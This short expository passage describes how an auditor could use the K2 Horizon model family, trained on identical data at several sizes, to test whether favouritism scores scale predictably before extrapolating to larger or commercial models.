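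K2 Horizon lets an auditor check the effect of size separately, because four of its models, from 3.7B to 36B, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. An auditor could fit a line to the favouritism scores of the three smaller models and see whether it predicts the score of the 36B model. A wrong prediction would be a good reason not to extend the line to a commercial model many times larger. The auditor could then try the 375B flagship, but an error there would be hard to interpret, because the flagship was trained on less text and uses a different amount of computing per token.
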